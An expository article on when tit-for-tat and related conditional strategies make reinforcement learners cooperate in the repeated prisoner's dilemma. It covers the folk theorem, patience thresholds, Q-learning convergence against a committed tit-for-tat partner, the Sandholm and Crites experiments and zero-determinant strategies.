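# When tit-for-tat and similar strategies guarantee cooperation among reinforcement learners in repeated games

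## Repeated games, conditional strategies and what the folk theorem leaves open

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Game theorists use such games to explain how people, firms and states can cooperate when no court or contract binds them. A player can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and expecting this response can give even a purely self-interested partner a reason to cooperate. A rule that makes a player's next action depend on earlier rounds is called a conditional strategy. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action.

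Economists established half a century ago that conditional strategies can support cooperation. It is harder to say whether players who start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error will arrive at such strategies. The question now matters in practice because sellers let learning programs set their prices. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

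### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S pose the same problem. The standard definition also requires 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation (3 per round) beats taking turns exploiting each other (2.5 per round on average).

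A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two self-interested players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Repetition helps cooperation only if the players do not know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can affect the future, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then cannot change what happens in round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, contrast this result with a game that has no last round, where cooperation can survive.

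In a game without a last round, players can total their payoffs by giving later rounds less weight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … is then worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a constant payoff x is worth x/(1 − γ). Multiplying a total by 1 − γ turns it into an average per round, on the same scale as the payoff table. We can also interpret γ as the probability that another round follows each round. Round t, counting from zero, then takes place with probability γᵗ, and the expected undiscounted total is the same sum. At γ = 0.9, the expected number of rounds is ten.

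### The named strategies

Tit-for-tat and its main rivals, grim trigger and Pavlov, are memory-one strategies, meaning that the next action depends only on what both players did in the previous round. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players chose the same action last round and otherwise defects. The previous round has four possible outcomes, and a strategy can respond to each in two ways, so there are sixteen memory-one strategies without randomisation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists all sixteen and reports how often each one cooperates against a copy of itself when players occasionally choose the wrong action by mistake.

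| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected | Cooperation with a copy, rare slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | 1/2 |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect | 0 |
| Pavlov | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate | 1 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | 0 |

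The last column can be worked out by tracing the effects of a single accidental defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another accident leads to steady cooperation or steady defection. Two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation. Two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then cooperate again. This ability to recover is part of Pavlov's appeal. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1993) reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. Generous tit-for-tat recovers by forgiving a defection with some fixed probability.

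### Equilibrium, credible threats and the minmax payoff

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another strategy while the partner keeps theirs. Two players who always defect are in Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperated in any round would get 0 instead of 1 in that round.

This definition is too weak for repeated games because it allows threats that a player would not want to carry out, as long as play never calls for them. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that never occur in play. If such an equilibrium includes a threat of punishment, the punisher would not gain by failing to carry it out.

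Tit-for-tat fails this test at the payoffs used here. After a round of mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players defect forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) to each. If one player instead cooperates once and then returns to tit-for-tat, the pair starts to alternate, and that player receives 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. This is worth 5γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1/(1 − γ) whenever γ exceeds 1/4. When γ is 1/4 or less, tit-for-tat is not even a Nash equilibrium, which requires a γ of at least 2/3. Grim trigger avoids this problem because defecting forever is the best reply to a partner who will defect forever.

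An equilibrium is strict if every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. Strictness matters for learners because their estimates are never exact, so when two actions are equally good, a learner may choose either one.

Two conditions limit the average payoffs an equilibrium can give. First, the pair of payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce it by mixing the four outcomes of the table in some proportion. The feasible pairs fill the quadrilateral with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Second, each player must get at least their minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because the worst a partner can do is defect and the best reply is to defect too. A player getting less than 1 could do better by defecting in every round.

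### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is nearly the converse, since almost everything that these two limits permit is an equilibrium for patient players. It got its name because game theorists shared the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a two-player version for any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff. For each such pair, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. The players must be able to see each other's past actions, and they need a public random signal, such as a coin toss, to mix outcomes in the right proportion. Without the signal, they can still get as close to the target payoffs as one likes.

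The proof relies on the threat of punishment. Both players follow a pattern of play that yields the target payoffs until one of them deviates, which triggers punishment. The deviator can gain only a bounded amount in one round. If punishment lowers the deviator's average payoff by d from then on, the discounted loss is dγ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Players who are patient enough therefore never deviate, because the loss would exceed the gain.

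Versions of the folk theorem differ in how they make the punishment credible. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), James Friedman has the players punish a deviation by switching permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The threat is credible because no player gains by leaving an equilibrium alone. (Fudenberg and Maskin remark that Friedman spoke only of Nash equilibria, though the strategies are in fact subgame-perfect.) This method can sustain only payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a harsher punishment wouldn't help, because the one-shot equilibrium already gives each player exactly the minmax payoff. In other games, such as two firms choosing how much to produce, the one-shot equilibrium gives players more than their minmax payoffs, so returning to it is a mild punishment and the method can't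 sustain some feasible payoffs.

Fudenberg and Maskin closed that gap with harsher but temporary punishments. After a deviation, both players hold each other to the minmax payoff for a set number of rounds and then go back to the original pattern. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it. Punishing also hurts the punisher, but both players carry it out because deviating would only delay the return to that pattern.

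With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem can fail without this condition, using an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The minmax payoff is 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

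### How patient the players must be

For grim trigger the threshold takes one line of algebra. If both players use it, each earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives R ≥ T(1 − γ) + γP, and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

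With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 1/2. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Eduardo Garrido-Merchán calculates that at γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67; at γ = 0.5, both are worth 6.0; and at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. He points out that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

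No other conditional strategy can sustain permanent cooperation between two players at a lower γ, since defecting forever limits the deviator to the minmax payoff. Milder punishments require a higher γ. Suppose the players answer a defection with n rounds of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. The deviator gains T − R = 2 at once and loses R − P = 2 in each of the n punishment rounds, so cooperation holds when γ + γ² + … + γⁿ ≥ 1. This requires a γ of at least about 0.54 with three rounds of punishment and about 0.62 with two. With one round, no γ below 1 is enough.

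That last case is Pavlov, which punishes for exactly one round. Bertrand and colleagues state its condition as γ > (T − R)/(R − P). The right side equals 1 at the payoffs used here, so no γ below 1 satisfies it. Results about Pavlov therefore need a smaller temptation to defect or a larger reward for cooperating.

### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that equilibria exist, but it doesn't explain how two players would come to use the strategies in its proof. The set of equilibria it establishes is also enormous. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every γ, and in some other equilibria one player exploits the other. Suppose a public coin decides in each round whether both players cooperate or the first player exploits the second, and any departure leads to defection forever. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. Because 1.5 is more than the 1 from mutual defection,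 the second player will accept this arrangement once γ reaches 0.8. At these payoffs, there is more than one equilibrium even below the grim-trigger threshold. For any γ of at least 1/4, two players can take turns exploiting each other under the same penalty.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting only that two agents reached an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is almost uninformative, because this excludes only infeasible payoffs and payoffs below the minmax. An informative report would identify which equilibrium they reached, which the folk theorem does not determine.

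Uncertainty about the partner does not alone shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In a game of long but known length, cooperation becomes possible again if each player allows a small probability that the other is "crazy" and will follow some fixed rule regardless of payoff. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the rule the "crazy" player is assumed to follow can restore essentially the whole range of payoffs in a two-player game.

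The theorem also assumes that players know a great deal. Manea's lecture notes, *Non-Cooperative Games*, state the standard assumption that all players know the game's actions and payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on. Equilibrium reasoning requires even more knowledge, because a player judges each deviation against the partner's actual strategy, including punishments that have never happened. A grim-trigger player and an unconditional cooperator behave identically until somebody defects, so a player who learns from experience can tell them apart only by defecting. Against grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently.

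Limited memory, by contrast, is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Players who ignore the past can sustain only equilibria of the one-shot game, but remembering one round is enough to play grim trigger. A version of the folk theorem also holds when players remember only finitely many rounds.

### Players who learn

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that use rewards to improve their behaviour. In its basic setting, the Markov decision process, one decision-maker faces a situation, or state, that changes with fixed probabilities depending on the action taken. Most of the theory on repeated games concerns two families of methods.

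Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For a learner that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the state is the pair of actions in that round, and the whole table has eight entries. Suppose both players have just cooperated, the learner now defects on a cooperating partner, and the current estimate for doing so is 20. The reward is 5. If the best estimate in the state that follows is 15, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the target is 5 + 13.5 = 18.5, and the estimate falls to 19.85. The partner's expected retaliation enters only through that 15. Most of the time the learner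 picks the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it tries an action at random, a scheme known as ε-greedy. In a Markov decision process where the learner goes on visiting every state, the estimates converge to the true values and the learner ends up acting optimally. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, credit this result to Watkins and Dayan.

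Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a table of values, in the direction that most increases payoff. The learner typically plays a whole repeated game, uses the rewards to estimate how a small change in each probability would affect its payoff, takes a small step and plays again. Suppose two players without memory play the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with probabilities x and y. The first player's expected payoff per round is 3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y), and its derivative with respect to x is −(1 + y). This is negative whatever the partner does, so each step moves the learner towards defection. The gradient can point towards cooperation only if the partner's later actions depend on the learner's earlier ones.

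Both methods were designed for an environment that does not change. The single-learner theory therefore applies unchanged when the partner's strategy is fixed, but not when the partner is also learning. A learner may estimate what defection earns while its partner is still forgiving, but that estimate is out of date once the learner's own defections have taught the partner to retaliate. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their strategies are fixed and wrong when all of them are changing at once. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that joint learning can then cycle or behave chaotically. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) starts from the known difficulty that strategies that follow the gradient need not converge, even in games with two players and two actions.

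Learners in a repeated game may also have several sets of values to converge to, whereas a single learner in a Markov decision process has only one correct set. For a Q-learner with a one-round memory playing against a copy of itself, Bertrand and colleagues list strategies that are optimal against themselves and so reproduce their own estimates. The list includes always defect, grim trigger and, for suitable payoffs, Pavlov, but not tit-for-tat.

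### Five kinds of guarantee

"Learners will cooperate" can therefore mean quite different things, and theorems that sound alike often establish different ones.

- Cooperation is the best reply to a committed partner. One player fixes a strategy such as tit-for-tat, the other learns, and the proof shows that the learner does best by cooperating. Why the first player should stay committed is a separate matter.

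- Two algorithms are in equilibrium. Here each player chooses a learning algorithm at the outset, and neither would gain by having chosen another. This is a learning equilibrium, and it constrains the people who pick the algorithms. Two algorithms can meet the condition and still lead to defection.

- Learning stays near cooperation once there. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a result of this sort for Q-learning: if two learners start with estimates close enough to those of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium and take small enough steps, then with probability as near to 1 as one likes their preferred actions never change. Always defecting is also a strict equilibrium, and the same argument protects it equally well.

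- Learning reaches cooperation from a given start. Bertrand and colleagues show that a Q-learner playing a copy of itself can begin by always defecting and end up at Pavlov. In the simplest version of their theorem the learner never explores, both copies share one table, and the initial estimates for cooperation must be optimistic within stated bounds. With other initial estimates the learner may never leave defection.

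- Learning spends most of its time at cooperation. Players who never stop experimenting never settle for good, since chance eventually carries them out of any pattern. A proof can still bound the share of rounds in which they cooperate, usually in the limit where experiments become rare. The same measure applies to fixed strategies with occasional slips, where two Pavlov players cooperate in nearly every round and two tit-for-tat players in only half.

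## A single learner facing a committed tit-for-tat player

Suppose one player commits to tit-for-tat for the whole game while the other uses Q-learning. The tit-for-tat player always copies the learner's last action, so a learner that remembers that action knows what its partner will do next. Garrido-Merchán uses this case to show how a repeated game can become an ordinary Markov decision process, the single-player setting for which Q-learning was designed.

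### Two states, two actions

The state is the partner's next move, either C (cooperate) or D (defect). The learner's action determines both its reward and the next state.

| State | Learner's action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | cooperate | 3 | C |
| C | defect | 5 | D |
| D | cooperate | 0 | C |
| D | defect | 1 | D |

Play starts in C, because tit-for-tat cooperates first. Let V(C) and V(D) be the values of playing as well as possible from each state. They satisfy

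V(C) = max { 3 + γV(C), 5 + γV(D) }

V(D) = max { 0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D) }.

In a Markov decision process, at least one optimal plan assigns a fixed action to each state, so the learner has only four plans to compare. The two that cooperate in C never reach D, so they produce the same play. The learner therefore chooses among cooperating forever, defecting forever and alternating.

| Pattern of play | Value from the start | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 |
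|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − γ) | 7.5 | 15 |
| Always defect | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 6.5 | 9 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − γ²) | 7.8125 | 13.889 |

Alternating is best at γ = 0.6 and cooperating at γ = 0.8. Garrido-Merchán notes that the same method finds the best reply to any partner that follows a fixed rule with finitely many internal states.

### How patient the learner must be

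Cooperating is at least as good as alternating when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ (T + γS)/(1 − γ²).

Multiplying by 1 − γ² gives R(1 + γ) ≥ T + γS, and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

The same threshold comes from considering a single lapse. A learner that defects on a cooperating partner gains T − R = 2 at once. To restore cooperation, it must then cooperate while the partner defects, which earns it 0 instead of 3. The lapse pays if 3γ is less than 2. At γ = 0.6 the cost is only 1.8, so one lapse followed by steady cooperation is worth 7.7, and lapsing at every opportunity is worth 7.8125. (Garrido-Merchán says that a single defection followed by a return earns less than permanent defection. At γ = 0.6 it earns more, 7.7 against 6.5, but the threshold does not depend on this.)

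Grim trigger needs a γ of only 1/2 because it never cooperates again after a defection. A player who has defected against it can do no better than mutual defection, which yields 2 less than mutual cooperation in every later round, or 3 less in total after discounting at γ = 0.6. Against tit-for-tat, the player can also restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the opponent defects. This extra option cannot make defecting less attractive, so tit-for-tat never works at a lower γ than grim trigger. It needs a higher one only if T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, both strategies have a threshold of 1/3.

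Pavlov also punishes for one round, but more mildly, because the other player can defect during that round and get P instead of S. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the thresholds for best replies to grim trigger and Pavlov and tests them on simulated Q-learners with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. At those payoffs, cooperation requires a γ of at least 0.4 against grim trigger and 0.67 against Pavlov, while the formula for tit-for-tat gives 0.5.

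A learner that has just defected can keep defecting, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) from that point, or return to steady cooperation, which is worth 3γ/(1 − γ). Returning is worth more if γ exceeds 1/3. Alternating between cooperation and defection beats permanent defection once γ exceeds 1/4. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect forever when γ is below 1/4, to alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate when it is above 2/3.

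A patient learner should cooperate in both states. At γ = 0.8, cooperating in C is worth 15 and defecting 14.6, while in D cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 10.6. The best reply is therefore to cooperate even after a defection, when tit-for-tat would defect, which is why two tit-for-tat players are not in subgame-perfect equilibrium. A partner that abandoned tit-for-tat and started defecting could easily exploit such a learner, getting 5 per round instead of 3 until the learner adapted.

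### Why Q-learning finds the best reply

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the learner's estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the average reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action.
- The learner keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state.
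- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. If the steps shrink too fast, the learner never fully corrects its initial guess. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the initial guess's weight in the estimate never falls below about 29%. If the steps do not shrink at all, random rewards keep moving the estimates.

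The proof turns the learner's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one experience. The cards lie in a pile with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial estimates. To take an action in a state, the player goes down the pile to the first card that matches both, discarding the cards above it. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for an older match. If there is none, the game ends and the player receives the initial estimate.

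Watkins and Dayan first show that the learner's current estimates are exactly the values of playing this card game optimally. An update with step size α gives weight α to the new experience and 1 − α to the old estimate, and the coin toss reproduces these weights. They then use the conditions on visits and step sizes to show that the card game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment as the pile grows. With a deep enough pile, the player takes so many steps before reaching the bottom that discounting makes the initial estimates almost irrelevant.

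A game against a committed tit-for-tat player satisfies the conditions on the environment, since it has two states, four possible rewards and fixed transitions. If γ is above 2/3 and the learner meets the other conditions, with probability 1 it eventually ranks cooperation above defection in both states and never reverses that ranking. This holds for any initial estimates, even if the learner doesn't know the payoffs or the partner's rule. The theorem covers the learner's estimates, not its actions, and a learner that keeps experimenting will still defect occasionally.

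If tit-for-tat makes no mistakes, nothing in the environment is random, so the step sizes do not need to shrink. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on reinforcement learning, gives this simpler version, in which bounded rewards and infinitely many visits to each state-action pair are enough for convergence. With a constant step size α, each pass through all four table entries multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − α(1 − γ). If the learner starts with estimates of zero and uses α = 1, twenty passes are enough to rank the actions correctly at γ = 0.8, and forty are enough at γ = 0.95.

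Tit-for-tat's mild punishment also makes it easier to learn from than grim trigger. Once the learner defects against grim trigger, it can never again sample the rewards of playing with a cooperating partner, so it would need to restart the game many times to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Against tit-for-tat, it can return to C by cooperating once.

### What can go wrong

**The learner remembers too little.** A learner with no memory has one estimate for each action. Its update target is the immediate reward plus γ times the higher of the two estimates. The second term is the same for both actions, so the targets differ only in the immediate reward, which is higher for defecting by 2 if the partner cooperates and by 1 if the partner defects. If the learner tries both actions at fixed random rates, its estimate for defecting ends up higher at every γ. Estimates that favour cooperation are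 never stable, but a learner that mostly follows its current estimates may still cooperate for long stretches, because a run of defections lowers only the estimate for defecting.

The learner needs to remember its own last action, because the tit-for-tat partner will copy it next. Remembering only the partner's last action is not enough, although tit-for-tat itself needs no more than that, because the partner's last action matches what the learner did two rounds ago.

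The failure comes from how Q-learning assigns credit for later rewards, since a policy-gradient learner can succeed without memory. Suppose it cooperates with the same probability x in every round. From the second round on, the partner also cooperates with probability x, so the learner's expected payoff per round is

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x²,

which increases all the way to x = 1. In the first round the partner cooperates anyway, so cooperating only costs the learner 2. Taking both into account, the gradient of the discounted total points towards cooperation at every x below 1 if γ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as before. Garrido-Merchán writes that policies without memory can sustain only mutual defection. This is right if neither player has a memory, but here the partner's memory is enough.

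**The learner is too impatient.** When γ is below 2/3, Q-learning still finds the best reply, but that reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting or to always defect, rather than to cooperate steadily. Alternating gives each player an average of 2.5 per round, and always defecting gives each player 1.

A stricter partner, such as one that defects for two rounds after each defection by the learner, can help sustain cooperation. The learner gains 2 by defecting once but loses 3γ + 3γ² in returning to cooperation, and the loss is larger once γ exceeds about 0.46. The threshold is 1/2, as with grim trigger, because permanent defection yields more than cooperation below that. The learner can still return to cooperation after experimenting, but it must remember its own last two actions.

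**The learner stops exploring too early.** Barto (1996), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, considers a learner that never explores and whose estimates all start at the same number, zero or lower. In each state, it sticks with whichever action it tries first, because the positive payoffs raise that action's estimate above the other's. If such a learner plays against tit-for-tat, starts with estimates of zero and breaks ties by tossing a coin, it has a 1/2 chance of cooperating forever, a 1/4 chance of alternating forever and a 1/4 chance of defecting forever, regardless of γ. High initial estimates prevent this, because each trial then lowers the estimate of the action tried and leads the learner to try the other.

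Exploration can also fade too quickly even if it never stops. Suppose a learner that has come to prefer cooperation explores with probability 1/t in round t. It will defect infinitely often, but twice in a row only finitely often, since the chance of doing so shrinks like 1/t². The theorem requires the learner to try defection in D infinitely often, so this learner doesn't meet its conditions. An exploration probability of 1/√t falls slowly enough to meet this requirement.

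**The tit-for-tat player makes mistakes.** Suppose the partner plays the wrong action with a fixed probability e in each round. The learner still faces a fixed environment, because the partner's intended action still depends only on the learner's last one. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out that a partner with a fixed strategy and a fixed rate of random actions defines a decision problem with a unique best reply for almost all payoffs, discount factors and error rates. But mistakes weaken the link between what the learner does and how the partner responds. Defecting in C now gains 2 − e on average, and being in D instead of C in the next round costs 3(1 − 2e). Cooperation is the best reply when

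γ ≥ (2 − e)/(3(1 − 2e)).

The threshold is about 0.72 if the partner makes mistakes in 5% of rounds and 0.79 at 10%. At 20% it reaches 1, so steady cooperation is never best for a learner with γ below 1.

Mistakes also make the rewards random, so the step sizes do have to shrink. At γ = 0.8 and an error rate of 10%, cooperating in C is worth only 0.02 more than defecting. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimates keep fluctuating by several tenths, so the action with the higher estimate keeps changing.

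### The experiments of Sandholm and Crites

An early experimental study supports these predictions. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Barto, whose project included the work, describes it in detail. The payoffs were a tenth of those used here, which does not change the thresholds. The main experiments used γ = 0.95 and ran 100 games of 300,000 rounds for each pairing. Learners with a lookup table and a one-round memory learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat within thousands of rounds.

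Other learners stored their estimates in recurrent neural networks, which can retain information from earlier rounds. The convergence theorem does not cover them, because changing one estimate in a network also changes others. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a lookup table. The networks learned to cooperate too, but took tens of thousands of rounds.

Sandholm and Crites also varied γ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, running 100 games of 100,000 rounds at each setting with a lookup-table learner.

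| γ | What the learner did in all 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | always defected |
| 0.25 to 0.65 | alternated |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | always cooperated |

This matches the calculated thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3. At exactly 1/4, alternating and always defecting are equally good. The learners distinguished small differences in value. For example, at γ = 0.7, on the payoff scale used here, cooperating in C is worth 10 and defecting is worth 9.9.

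They did so without the endless exploration that the theorem requires. At first they chose actions almost at random, then gradually came to favour the action with the higher estimate. Under the schedule Barto gives, they stopped exploring altogether after about 6,200 rounds. A limited number of trials can be enough for a learner with a lookup table and an error-free partner to rank the actions correctly.

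Results were much less consistent when two learners played each other. Clear cooperation seldom emerged, even at γ = 0.95. Two lookup-table learners sometimes settled into cycles that favored one player, such as alternating between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, and pairs that included a neural-network learner cooperated significantly less. The outcome also depended heavily on the exploration schedule, and slower schedules tended to produce more cooperation. A learner with a longer memory did slightly better than a partner with a shorter one, but pairs cooperated most when both remembered only one round. Sandholm and Crites attribute the difficulty partly to both players learning at once, so that neither faced a fixed environment.

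## Strategies that tie the partner's payoff to one's own

The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers only that algorithm, and only if the learner remembers and explores enough. Another argument for tit-for-tat holds for any partner. Whether the partner learns, follows a fixed rule or chooses at random, the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than T − S.

### The payoff-difference bound

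The players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, and the defector then gets T − S = 5 more. The gap between their totals is therefore 5 times the difference in their numbers of defections. The tit-for-tat player defects in a round exactly when the partner defected in the round before, so it has matched all of the partner's defections except one in the latest round, if there was one. The partner is ahead by 5 if it defected in that round, and otherwise the totals are equal.

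Here is a ten-round example.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's action | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | |
| Tit-for-tat's action | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Partner's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| Tit-for-tat's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 23 |

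After nine rounds both players have 23 points, and the partner finishes 5 ahead by defecting in the last round. The partner would have scored more by cooperating throughout (30), and the most by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting in the last (32).

The bound also limits what the partner can earn. Because 2R > T + S, the two players together never get more than 2R in a round. The partner's total over n rounds is at most half the joint total plus half the largest possible gap, so its average is at most R + (T − S)/(2n). That is 3.25 after ten rounds and 3.0025 after a thousand. In the long run it cannot exceed R. (With T = 7 the condition on 2R fails, and a partner that alternates would average 3.5.)

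The partner must cooperate almost always to average R. Suppose it defects k times in a row and then cooperates again. It earns 5 in the first of these k + 1 rounds, 1 in each of the next k − 1, and 0 in the last, for a total of k + 4. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3k + 3. Defecting therefore lowers its total by 2k − 1, which is at least 1 per defection, so a partner that defects in 10% of rounds averages at most 2.9.

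Any learner that seeks the highest long-run average payoff should therefore cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, whatever its algorithm or memory length. But it may not learn to do so. The Q-learner without memory faces the same payoffs and still comes to value defection more than cooperation.

### Zero-determinant strategies

Tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of strategies that fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered the family and named its members zero-determinant strategies, after the determinant set to zero in their proof. Ethan Akin (2013), in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a shorter proof of the same result.

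Suppose one player commits to a memory-one strategy. It cooperates with probability p₁ after mutual cooperation, p₂ after only the partner defected, p₃ after only it defected itself, and p₄ after mutual defection. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with those four outcomes. The committed player cooperates in a share w₁ + w₂ of all rounds. Counting the same actions by what happened one round earlier gives p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄. In a long game the two counts agree, so

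(p₁ − 1)w₁ + (p₂ − 1)w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄ = 0.

This holds whatever the partner does. Now let the committed player choose its probabilities so that the coefficient for each outcome equals

φ [ (own payoff − κ) − χ(partner's payoff − κ) ],

where φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The equation then says that the committed player's average u and the partner's average v satisfy

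u − κ = χ(v − κ).

The committed player's average differs from κ by χ times as much as the partner's does, so the two averages are equal when the partner's is κ. Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, where κ cancels and u = v. Its coefficients, 0, −1, 1 and 0, are the payoff differences 0, −5, 5 and 0 multiplied by φ = 1/5.

Press and Dyson's worked example has κ = P = 1, χ = 3 and φ = 1/26.

| Previous round | (own − 1) − 3(partner's − 1) | Coefficient | Probability of cooperating |
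|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the committed player defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This player's average payoff always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by three times as much as its partner's does. If the partner cooperates in every round, the committed player defects in 4/11 of them and averages 41/11 (about 3.73), while the partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91).

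Strategies with κ = P and χ > 1 are called extortionate. Generous strategies have κ = R instead, so the committed player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. A generous strategy with χ = 2 and φ = 1/10 cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares the average payoffs under each strategy, with the committed player's first.

| Committed player | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner's gain from cooperating |
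|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 | 0.91 |

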